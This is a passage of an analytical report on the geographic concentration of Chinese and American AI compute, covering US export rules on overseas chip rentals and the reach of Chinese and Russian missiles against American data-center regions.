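Ulanqab is also close to its customers. Sources put it 240 to 350 km from Beijing, less than two hours by train. People's Daily reports a delay of 2.1 ms on the fiber link to Beijing, and Caixin reports 4 ms, which may be the round-trip time. Both are well within the 20 ms target.

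Wang also told Caixin that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users. Developers don't seem to follow this split strictly. TechNode reported that DeepSeek wants to use its 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference. Users in Beijing would face a delay of a few milliseconds, which is too short to matter to them.

#### Plans

Ulanqab had 720,000 server racks in October 2026, and 460,000 of them were running (Zhang 2026, *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*). People's Daily reports that the city has signed agreements for 109 projects with more than 7 million standard racks. Chinese statistics conventionally count 2.5 kilowatts as one standard rack, so the agreements amount to about 17.5 GW. That is more than the combined IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory, but companies are unlikely to build all of it soon.

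Some projects are much further along. Nearly 30,000 workers are building 22 of them in Ulanqab's high-tech zone. Envision designed its 2 GW campus for up to a million AI chips, but it hasn't named the chips or said who will use them. VNET plans three gigawatt-class clusters in China by 2036, including one in Ulanqab. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center for training its models and switched on part of it. The Star reports that the site is in northern or northwestern China but doesn't name the city.

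Chip supply could limit these plans more than power does. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would use only part of its planned gigawatt of capacity, and TechNode notes that even their delivery depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### Guizhou, Ningxia and Gansu

Guizhou, a hilly province in the southwest, was an early center for data storage, and Apple, Tencent and Huawei have data centers there. China Daily reports that most of the province's data centers used to focus on storage, but that AI now accounts for nearly 97% of the province's 92,600 petaflops of computing capacity. As in Ulanqab, the share of racks that run AI may be lower, because storage servers add almost nothing to a total in petaflops. Guizhou had aimed for 150,000 petaflops by the end of 2025 and was well short of that in September.

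Ningxia has the widest gap between its AI ambitions and the evidence of AI use. MERICS's *Oceans of data lift all boats* places its cluster in Zhongwei, more than 1,200 km from the metropolis the cluster is meant to serve. Two thirds of Zhongwei's data-center capacity was idle in 2021, and a manager at a local data investment company later said that the site still mainly rented out racks for undemanding work. Zhongwei aims to have 800,000 petaflops by 2027, more than twice what Inner Mongolia has now. Hanso, who found the target in government documents, thinks it looks unfeasible.

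Other sources suggest a larger role for Ningxia. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) maps China's largest data-center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, but the map covers all data centers, so a large cluster may hold few AI chips. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists a 1 GW project in Zhongwei, Ningxia, among the country's biggest.

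Gansu's cluster is in Qingyang, which had 50,000 petaflops at the end of 2024 and aimed to double that within a year. Hanso doesn't separate AI from other work for Gansu or Ningxia, so the best available evidence is qualitative. In March 2026 a government-run trade newspaper reported that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing. Beijing's telecommunications association found that many western data centers were storing data instead of processing it, which Chinese analysts have nicknamed "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

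### The compute that stayed in the east

Hebei, the province around Beijing, came first in the ranking that Irene and Nick cite. Much of its compute is in Zhangjiakou, a city northwest of Beijing on the way to Ulanqab. Zhangjiakou belongs to an eastern hub but attracts data centers for the same reasons as Inner Mongolia, including plentiful wind and solar power. Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab has overtaken Zhangjiakou as China's largest base for AI computing, mainly because of cheaper power.

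Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a campus in the Zhangjiakou area with 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Huawei's campus at Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e compared with Horinger's 81,000. Epoch thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20 there, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The H20 performs few calculations per second but moves data in and out of memory very quickly, which makes it good for inference (running models to answer users). The campus's H100e figure therefore understates how useful it is for inference.

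The Yangtze River Delta has several centers of compute, none of them dominant. Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang all made the top seven in the 2025 ranking. The program's Wuhu cluster is farther upriver in Anhui, and DeepSeek deployed its R1 model there in early 2025. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, still ranks the delta first for competitiveness among the regions it has assessed, but expects high electricity prices and limits on energy use to hold back its growth.

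In the south, the program steers new data centers to Shaoguan, in Guangdong's cheaper interior, instead of the crowded Pearl River Delta. Guangdong as a whole ranked second in 2025. Ma thinks the smaller clusters in Guangdong and the Yangtze delta mainly serve Alibaba, Tencent and similar companies, which also have data centers in the west.

These rankings show that the eastern hubs have kept a large part of China's data-center capacity. They don't count AI capacity separately, so they can't show what share of the country's AI chips is in the east.

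### Where the next data centers are going

BloombergNEF reported in September 2026 that more than half of China's data-center pipeline is in the north and northwest. It expects that area, which includes Inner Mongolia, to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers as the country's top source of computing capacity by 2028. By 2030, the area could have a third of the capacity in active use.

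This forecast is compatible with Irene and Nick's ranking because it describes future construction, while the ranking describes what already existed in 2025. The north and northwest would lead with only a third of the country's capacity in 2030 because the other two thirds would be spread across several regions, including the eastern cities.

The direction of the buildout is more certain than its timing. BloombergNEF warns that government enthusiasm could lead to the overcapacity seen in other Chinese industries. Beijing now requires large projects to get national approval before construction, which could delay or stop some that are already planned.

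### Why estimates of China's total differ so much

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. The research firm behind the report, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 facilities and counted over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. The Chinese total excludes about 20 GW of projects with scheduled dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced.

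They blame much of the disagreement on poor disclosure. ByteDance, which uses about a fifth of the country's delivered capacity, is private and doesn't publish the accounts a listed company would. It also rents nearly all of its data centers, and several of the largest landlords have never been listed either. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

Estimates also differ because they count different kinds of data centers. Blackridge Research counts all data centers and puts China's installed capacity at about 40 GW in 2026. Xie and colleagues count only documented AI sites and project 2.5 GW for 2030, one-sixteenth as much. SemiAnalysis's figure of 24 GW also covers all data centers, so it doesn't show how much AI compute China has.

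Counting chips avoids some of these problems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
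| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100e inside China. A reader of the article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit calculations, as Inner Mongolia's figures seem to, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. The two estimates come from quite different methods, so their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

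At Horinger's 480 H100e per megawatt, China's 1.8 million H100e would need about 3.8 GW, less than a sixth of SemiAnalysis's 24 GW. The estimate is rough because H20s need much more power per H100e than Huawei's chips do, while smuggled Nvidia chips generally need less. It suggests that Xie and colleagues' projection for 2030 is already too low, and that most of China's data-center power is still used for work other than AI.

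### How much of it is idle?

Reports of idle capacity in China mix up empty racks with underused servers. Racks are easier to count. Hanso cites a finding that companies were using only 34 to 41% of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. The rate is higher in Inner Mongolia, at about 76% in Horinger New Area. In Ulanqab, 64% of racks are running, though some of the others may be new.

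Evidence on server utilization is thinner. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives utilization rates as low as 20 to 30% for some western data centers, against an official goal of more than 60%. Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's report that an AI center outside one western city had filled less than half of its racks and used its installed servers less than 30% of the time.

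China can be short of AI capacity even when it has empty data centers. Everlyn and colleagues trace this to the Chinese industry's history of building for many small customers, while American companies were already building huge campuses for a few large ones. A hall built for ordinary servers lacks the power and cooling that AI racks need, so a company can't simply move AI chips into an empty one. Some data centers in western China also can't run the jobs that eastern customers send because they have the wrong hardware or software.

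Local officials had reason to build anyway, because data centers brought subsidies and investment. Struggling property developers also saw data centers as a place to put their money. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they find customers and install equipment.

### Chinese compute abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies is in other countries. This is its least certain figure, because cloud companies don't reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. The largest share of this overseas compute is in Southeast Asia, especially in a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Epoch AI lists two large AI data centers in Johor, but its overview doesn't say who uses them.

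Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-center capacity that Chinese tech giants lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, reaching nearly 4 GW. Their forecast doesn't include the hundreds of thousands of chips these companies rent from Western cloud providers.

Data centers in Malaysia attract Chinese companies because they could install recent Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these data centers for large training runs, because of latency. This seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, not with engineers in Beijing. The reader who mentioned the government speech made a similar objection, and suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger barrier.

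The United States has tightened its rules on this compute twice in 2026. In May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that exporters need a license to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, anywhere in the world, and have needed one since 2023. According to Quartz (2026), the guidance followed concern that Chinese companies were getting advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that someone else owned.

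A second rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers renting. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of calculations per second by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a cluster that would draw less than 1 MW. Companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between sites, because linked data centers count together.

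The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipment. The exemption doesn't cover the limit on Chinese customers, so Oracle could ship chips to its own site in Johor without a license but would generally need one to rent more than the threshold amount to ByteDance.

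Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. Even if no data center is attacked, Chinese companies could lose much of their overseas compute if the Commerce Department refuses many of these licenses.

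## Which country's compute is packed into fewer places?

American AI compute is probably more concentrated by state than Chinese AI compute is by province. Texas had 21% of American AI capacity in 2024, and Inner Mongolia had about 13% of China's AI compute in mid-2026. The evidence shows no clear difference at the scale of cities and campuses, partly because no public source breaks down both countries' compute the same way.

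### Two measures

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of a country's compute in its top few regions, but this ignores how compute is split among those regions. A country with 20% in each of its top three regions and a country with 50%, 5% and 5% both score 60%, though the second depends far more on one region.

The concentration index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, captures this difference by squaring each region's share before adding them up:

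index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The top three regions add 0.12 to the index in the first country and 0.255 in the second. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a study of how AI affects American jobs, applies the same formula to industries and gives its range as near 0 for perfect diversification to 1 for total concentration.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized places that would produce the same score. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) does this for companies. Its index for AI compute and hardware suppliers is 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equally sized companies, although the network has 740 members.

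An index also depends on the total used to calculate the shares. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates one for private AI investment in the three leading countries and explicitly avoids calling it global because it leaves out every other country. Figures for AI campuses need the same care because nobody has a complete list of the campuses.

### American states

The state totals from Xie and colleagues are the best basis for an American index because they use the same method for 2024 and 2030. A dash means that Xie and colleagues give no exact figure.

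| | Share in 2024 | Squared | Share in 2030 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 20.7% | 0.043 | 34.3% | 0.117 |
| Virginia | 19.6% | 0.038 | 8.5% | 0.007 |
| Tennessee | 12.0% | 0.014 | – | – |
| Louisiana | – | – | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Pennsylvania | – | – | 10.2% | 0.010 |
| These states together | 52% | 0.095 | 64% | 0.147 |

The sums in the last row are minimums for the whole country, because every other state with AI capacity adds to the index. In 2024 the unlisted states had 4.4 GW between them, and none had more than Tennessee's 1.1 GW. The index would be highest if four of them had 1.1 GW each, which would make it 0.152. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 0.176 for 2030.

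The American index was therefore between 0.095 and 0.152 in 2024 and would be between 0.147 and 0.176 in 2030. Concentration almost certainly rises in this projection, since the two ranges barely overlap. The 2024 range is equivalent to compute being split equally among 7 to 11 states, and the 2030 range to an equal split among about 6.

Comparing the 52% and 64% in the table overstates the change, because the first figure covers three states and the second covers four. The top three states would hold 55% in 2030, only slightly more than in 2024. Most of the rise in the index comes from Texas, which accounts for four fifths of the 2030 minimum. If companies built only half of the 12.1 GW projected for Texas and everything planned elsewhere, the minimum would fall to 0.085, lower than in 2024.

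### What "one-seventh" of China means

Inner Mongolia had 315,000 petaflops of compute in May 2026, including 297,000 of AI compute, "accounting for about one-seventh of China's total," according to *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* (Yuan and Guo, 2026). That total could be all of China's compute or only its AI compute.

Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) puts China's AI compute at 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March, and Digital China Summit's *China’s intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) puts it at 2.19 million at the end of June. If capacity grew steadily between those dates, it was about 2.08 million petaflops at the end of May. Inner Mongolia's 297,000 petaflops is 14.3% of that, or about one-seventh.

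The other reading is right only if all of China's computing totals just 2.2 million petaflops, which would leave about 120,000 for all ordinary data centers combined. Jiangsu province alone had about 23,000 petaflops of ordinary computing at the end of 2025, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026), so the 120,000 figure isn't impossible, but it looks too low.

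The national total is uncertain. The head of a state data institute put AI compute at 2.4 million petaflops at the end of June (Internet Info Agency, 2026), about 10% above the other figure for that date. *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* (Li and Yuan, 2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure of 2.45 million for the end of July, when Inner Mongolia had 326,000. That puts Inner Mongolia's share at 13.3%, slightly less than "one-seventh".

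The Horinger cluster, in Hohhot and Ulanqab, had 273,000 petaflops of AI compute in May. That was 92% of Inner Mongolia's total and about 12 to 13% of the AI compute in China. These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### From buildings to power grids

Counting the Horinger cluster as one place or two makes a large difference to the index. Lian (2026), a report from early June, puts Hohhot's total capacity at just over 125,000 petaflops, and Inner Mongolia News' *呼和浩特：绿电筑云 算力向新* (2026) puts it at 150,000 in August, of which 146,000 was for AI. Hohhot therefore had between 43 and 52% of the cluster in May. By late summer it had about 6% of national AI compute, and Ulanqab had about 7%. The cluster adds about 0.017 to China's index if it is counted as one place, and half that if it is counted as two cities, because splitting a place into equal parts divides its contribution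 by the number of parts.

Using smaller units always makes a country's compute look more dispersed. At Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The campus would be about eight buildings of that size, so counting buildings instead of campuses would cut its contribution to an eighth.

The five largest campuses that Epoch tracks have 28% of the IT power at its 99 sites. All five are American, but 28% isn't their share of American compute, because some of the 99 sites are in China and Malaysia. The index for all 99 sites is between 0.022 and 0.046, depending on how the remaining power is spread across the other 94.

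Epoch estimates that it tracks 46% of the world's AI compute, and the United States had about 75% of the world total in 2025. If the five campuses' share of the tracked compute equals their share of the tracked power, they have roughly 13% of the world's AI compute and 17% of America's. Counting only Epoch's uncertainty about its coverage, the 17% figure could be anywhere from 11 to 30%.

By the same method, Colossus 2 has about 5% of American AI compute. The VNET campus in Ulanqab, with 123,000 H100e, also has about 5% of China's official total. So the two countries could depend about equally on a single campus, even though Colossus 2 is twelve times as large. But Epoch may have missed a bigger campus in China. The Digital China Summit reported 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, up from 42 at the end of 2025, but not their sizes. Three of the 52 are probably in Hohhot,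 which reports three AI clusters on that scale.

The table shows the largest identifiable share at each scale. The entry for Northern Virginia assumes that the region has 80% of Virginia's AI capacity, the same as its share of the state's data-center industry.

| Scale | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | Colossus 2, about 5% | VNET in Ulanqab, about 5% |
| City or metropolitan area | Northern Virginia, about 16% in 2024 and 7% in 2030 | Ulanqab, about 7% |
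| State or province | Texas, 21% in 2024 and 34% in 2030 | Inner Mongolia, about 13% |

Inner Mongolia is much larger than Texas, but nearly all of its compute is in two cities. Xie and colleagues project that America's four largest campuses, two of them in Texas, will hold 29% of the country's capacity in 2030, so a few sites could matter a great deal even though the country has hundreds.

Sites can also be grouped by power grid, a still larger unit, which matters because many sites on one grid can lose power together. Virginia and Pennsylvania are both in PJM, the largest American regional grid. Counting the two states as one unit raises the minimum American index for 2030 from 0.147 to 0.164. Together with Texas, they would have 53% of national capacity, but the share on PJM and Texas's main grid will be lower because some Texas sites are outside that grid and others will generate their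 own power.

Data centers can also be spread very unevenly within a single grid. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) models where companies would build within the PJM grid by 2040. In its high-demand case, nine zones have data centers of all kinds, but Dominion's zone in Virginia has 32.5 GW, more than half of the total, while the next largest has 5.9 GW. This case is extreme, with about twice the data-center demand that Dominion itself forecasts for 2046.

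### Petaflops, electricity or racks?

Ulanqab's share of China falls by more than half if the measure is racks instead of AI compute:

| Measure | Ulanqab | China | Ulanqab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, summer 2026 | at least 171,000 petaflops | 2.45 million petaflops | about 7% |
| Data-center electricity over six months | 4 billion kWh in early 2026 | 85 billion kWh on average in 2025 | under 5% |
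| Racks in use, 2026 | 460,000 in October | 14.45 million in March | about 3% |

The national electricity figure is half of the 170 billion kilowatt-hours reported for 2025 in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (Wang, 2026), and the rack count comes from GMT8 Press. Both totals have grown since, so Ulanqab's true shares are somewhat lower. Both totals also include ordinary data centers, while the petaflops measure only AI compute.

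AI compute is the most relevant of the three measures for strike exposure, but electricity use helps track change over time. According to Wang, electricity use grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years at Inner Mongolia's data centers, 39.5% across all eight national hubs, and 33.3% at the hub around Beijing. If these are compound rates, Inner Mongolia's share of the hubs' electricity use grew by about 70% in three years, while the Beijing hub's share fell by about 13%. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab's use rose 85% in a single year. These figures suggest that Chinese compute is concentrating in Inner Mongolia, although the region started from a small base.

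Texas also has a smaller share of electricity use than of capacity. In 2024, its AI data centers used 15% of the electricity consumed by American AI data centers and had 21% of the capacity. In 2030, they would use 29% of the electricity and have 34% of the capacity. Texas's share would grow by more than half on both measures.

The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's official 1,882 exaflops with the country's computing power in the Top500 list of supercomputers. The official figure is the 16-bit speed of AI chips across the country, while the Top500 ranks machines on a 64-bit test. Owners also choose whether to enter their machines, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes. The ratio of 6,000 therefore mixes two different measures and doesn't show how much compute China is hiding.

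### How far the comparison can go

A Chinese index comparable to the American one would need AI compute for every province on the same date. Only a few provinces have usable figures:

| Province or region | AI compute (petaflops) | Date | Share of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 326,000 | July 2026 | 13% |
| Guizhou | over 135,000 | end of 2025 | 8% |
| Zhejiang | up to 193,000 | July 2026 | up to 8% |
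| Gansu | over 100,000 | end of 2025 | 6% |
| Jiangsu | 65,510 | end of 2025 | 4% |

The shares for the end of 2025 use a national total of 1.59 million petaflops from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Guizhou's figure is 90% of the 150,000 petaflops that China Daily (2026) reports, which means the province reached its 2025 target. To do so, it would have had to add more than 57,000 petaflops in about three months, so a change in counting may explain part of the increase. The figure for Qingyang, Gansu's main cluster, comes from Hu and Ma's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (2026). Zhejiang's figure is the least reliable, because it comes from Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service, and may include ordinary computing.

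These five provinces have about 40% of China's AI compute and add 0.037 to its index, so the index is at least that high. If no other province has more compute than Inner Mongolia, the index is at most about 0.11. Leaving out Zhejiang widens the range to 0.03–0.12. China's AI compute is therefore probably less concentrated by province than US compute was by state in 2024, and very probably less than US compute would be in 2030. The main doubt is whether another province has more than Inner Mongolia, which Li and Yuan describe only as "among the leading hubs." Hebei and Guangdong are the obvious candidates, since they came first and second in the 2025 ranking of provinces.

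Grouping compute into larger regions again changes the result. Li and Yuan report that the eight hubs have more than 80% of national AI compute, while Internet Info Agency gives nearly 90%. Even if the seven hubs other than Inner Mongolia were equal in size, China's index by hub would be at least 0.08 on the first figure and 0.10 on the second. Inner Mongolia may not be the largest hub. The Yangtze River Delta hub has nearly 260,000 petaflops in Zhejiang and Jiangsu alone, and it also includes Shanghai and Anhui.

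The data allow a reasonable comparison of large regions and a good comparison of the United States in 2024 and 2030, but not a full index of campuses for either country. Pilz and colleagues think their list of AI supercomputers represents the split between countries fairly well, though it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. The list is much less reliable for measuring concentration within a country, because it leaves out systems with less than 1% of the leading system's performance.

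## Which weapons can reach American data centers?

Nuclear missiles from China or Russia can reach every American data center. With conventional weapons, Russia can hit large parts of the country, while China is only beginning to threaten Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. The largest AI campuses are farther from China than the published range of any Chinese conventional missile.

### How far the campuses are from the sea

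The shortest path between two places on the globe is an arc of a great circle, a circle whose center is the center of the Earth. If φ is latitude, λ is longitude and Δ is the difference between the two places, the length of the arc is:

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)

distance = 2R × arcsin(√a)

*R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Memphis, for example, is about 4.8 degrees north and 1 degree west of the nearest part of the Mississippi coast, so *a* is about 0.0018 and the distance is about 540 km.

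The table applies the formula to the centers of cities and counties, not the campuses. Distances are to the open ocean, ignoring bays and the Great Lakes.

| Place | AI compute nearby | Distance to the sea | Distance to the nearest Chinese territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Many sites | 220 km | 9,500 km |
| Monroe, Louisiana | Hyperion (planned) | 330 km | 9,900 km |
| Atlanta, Georgia | Fairwater Atlanta | 380 km | 9,900 km |
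| Memphis, Tennessee | Colossus 2 | 540 km | 9,600 km |
| Abilene, Texas | Stargate Abilene | 550 km | 9,500 km |
| Columbus, Ohio | Prometheus | 690 km | 9,300 km |
| South Bend, Indiana | New Carlisle | 1,000 km | 9,100 km |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google's cluster | 1,300 km | 8,800 km |

The five largest operating campuses average about 650 km from the sea, weighted by IT power, which is three times as far as Loudoun. But the shift away from Virginia doesn't always add that much distance, since Hyperion is closer to the sea than Memphis or Abilene.

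Except for Loudoun, the data center sites farthest from the sea are the closest to China, because the shortest path from China to the middle of the United States crosses the Arctic. Omaha, for example, is closer to China than Atlanta is.

### What distance from the sea costs an attacker

The stand-off margin is a weapon's range minus the target's distance from the coast. It is the farthest offshore that a ship, submarine or aircraft could be and still hit the target. A generic missile with a range of 1,500 km has a margin of 1,500 − 540 = 960 km against Memphis, 1,280 km against Loudoun and 200 km against Omaha. If the margin is negative, the missile can't reach the target from the sea.

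If compute moves from Loudoun to Abilene, this missile has to be launched 330 km closer to shore, which cuts its margin by about a quarter. The defender then has less ocean to watch, but the missile can still reach Abilene. A missile with a range of 500 km could hit Loudoun from 280 km offshore but couldn't reach Abilene. Moving inland therefore protects much better against short-range weapons than against long-range ones.

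These margins are upper limits. They hold only if the missile flies straight and achieves its full published range, and if nothing stops it or its launcher on the way.

Distance is one reason why adversaries might spare data centers on American soil. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in neighboring countries across the Persian Gulf, but it has no comparable way to reach Virginia. The American intelligence agencies' yearly report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), still counts the "vast oceans" between the United States and other great powers among the country's advantages. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, nonetheless sees no reason why adversaries would spare American data centers after Iran's attacks, and notes that Loudoun and its neighboring counties have more than 300 of them a short drive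 from the Pentagon.

### Nuclear missiles reach every region

The oceans give no shelter from an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a ground-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 km that typically has a nuclear warhead. According to DIA (2025), a one-page assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, existing ICBMs can hit any part of the United States, and so can ballistic missiles from Chinese and Russian submarines. The agency gives approximate inventories for each country:

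| Type of missile | China, 2025 | China, 2035 | Russia, 2025 | Russia, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 400 | 700 | 350 | 400 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 72 | at least 132 | 192 | 192 |
| Hypersonic missiles | 600 | 4,000 | 200–300 | 1,000 |
| Land-attack cruise missiles | 1,000 | 5,000 | 300–600 | 5,000 |

The ICBM totals for 2035 include up to 60 Chinese missiles and fewer than 12 Russian ones that would enter a low orbit before coming down on their targets, so their distance from a target hardly matters.

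A data center in Nebraska is no safer from nuclear missiles than one in Virginia. But firing them at data centers would start a nuclear war, in which the loss of compute would be a small part of the damage.

Most of the expected growth is in the types of missile for which distance matters more. The ballistic missiles in the first two rows are expected to increase by about 40% in ten years, and the hypersonic and cruise missiles in the last two rows six- or sevenfold. The agency's totals, including the few missiles that North Korea has and that Iran might build, match ODNI's estimate that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the United States now and more than 16,000 will by 2035.

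Those totals count whole inventories, not just the missiles that could hit Texas. DIA published its assessment to show what Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defense system, would have to stop. A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way, but it doesn't necessarily fly far. The agency thinks China may have deployed one conventional hypersonic glider that can reach Alaska, so most of China's 600 hypersonic missiles probably can't reach any American state from Chinese soil.

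### Cruise missiles need a launcher nearby

A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere under power, like an aircraft, and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military, gives China's ground-launched cruise missiles a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. They can't reach even the nearest Alaskan islands from Chinese soil. China would have to get a ship, submarine or bomber most of the way across the Pacific before it could hit Texas with missiles of similar range.

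China's bombers would struggle to reach American data centers. The Department of War estimates that an H-6 bomber can fly about 3,500 km out and still return, and that its land-attack missiles extend its total reach to between 4,000 and 5,500 km. Seattle is about 7,000 km from the nearest Chinese territory. Refueling in the air would extend the bomber's reach, and Chinese crews have begun flying closer to America. In July 2024, Chinese and Russian bombers made their first joint patrol into the zone off Alaska where the United States requires aircraft to identify themselves.

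Russia has fewer land-attack cruise missiles than China but can threaten much more of the United States. DIA finds that Russia can already strike "large portions" of the country with cruise missiles from aircraft, ships, submarines and ground launchers. Russia's eastern tip is less than 100 km from Alaska. China is only beginning to field similar capabilities against Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. This could change by 2035 if each country does have 5,000 of these missiles by then, but China would also need enough launchers that can operate far from home.

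The Department of War thinks that, for now, Chinese strikes against foreign forces would probably be effective out to about 2,800 to 3,700 km from the Chinese mainland. Beyond that distance, part of the difficulty is probably tracking ships and aircraft. Data centers don't move, so tracking wouldn't be an obstacle to attacking them, but the lack of nearby launchers would be.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College expect building inside the United States or China to protect data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." This seems right for cruise missiles, since a country that brought its warships or bombers within range of Tennessee would be taking a very large step toward open war, if it weren't already in one. Vogt and Kollars add that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses,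 military planners will have to think about defending them anyway.

### The DF-27 and the protection of the ocean

China's DF-27 missile weakens this protection because it can reach part of the American mainland when launched from China. The Department of War lists it as a conventional ICBM already in service, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km. The department's reports for 2021 and 2022 described it as still in development. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) states that China is the first country publicly assessed to have fielded a conventional ICBM.

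The table compares the weapon ranges that the Department of War reports with distances from the nearest Chinese territory. A launcher deeper inside China would reach less of the United States.

| Chinese conventional weapon | Published range | American states within reach |
|---|---|---|
| DF-17 and DF-21 ballistic missiles | 1,500–2,000 km | None |
| CJ-10 and CJ-100 cruise missiles | 1,500–2,000 km | None |
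| DF-26 ballistic missile | 3,000–4,000 km | Western edge of Alaska |
| H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles | 4,000–5,500 km combined | Parts of Alaska |
| DF-27 ballistic missile | 5,000–8,000 km | Alaska, Hawaii and the northwest of the mainland |

None of the largest AI campuses is in the northwest. Omaha is the closest to China of the eight places in the earlier table, and it is about 800 km beyond the DF-27's maximum published range. Memphis and Abilene are at least 1,500 km beyond it.

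Future campuses may be within range of China's DF-27 missile. Vogt and Kollars mention a planned 7.2 GW site in Montana, and much of that state is within 8,000 km of Chinese territory. Montana's distance from the Pacific, hundreds of kilometers, could protect a campus there fairly well against missiles launched from ships, but not against a DF-27 launched from China.

A conventional missile with a somewhat longer range could reach all eight places. China already has nuclear missiles that fly far enough. In September 2024 it fired an unarmed DF-31B about 11,000 km into the Pacific, and every place in the earlier table is less than 10,000 km from Chinese territory. No public American assessment says China has a conventional missile with that range, but Chinese strategists are interested in one. Erickson quotes a prediction from a 2020 textbook for senior Chinese officers that conventional missiles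 capable of "rapid global precision attacks" will become important to major powers.

To seriously threaten American compute, such a missile would need accuracy as well as range, because a conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target than a nuclear one does. An attacker would also need many missiles to hit many campuses, and advanced missiles are expensive and slow to build. ODNI expects China, Russia and others to combine them with cheaper, expendable weapons, but those usually lack the range to cross an ocean.

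### Why a conventional missile could look nuclear

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines and radars then track its path, but neither shows what kind of warhead it carries. Because ICBMs have almost always been nuclear weapons, American commanders who saw one coming from China would have good reason to expect a nuclear warhead. They would have about half an hour to decide what to do. The DF-27 makes that decision harder because it may carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Erickson notes that the Pentagon's 2024 report listed a nuclear warhead among the missile's possible payloads.

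Northern Virginia's data centers are near the Pentagon, and Omaha's are near the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. If China built a conventional missile that could reach those regions and fired it at data centers there, the United States could mistake the attack for an attempt to cripple American nuclear command, even if it could tell roughly where the missile was heading.

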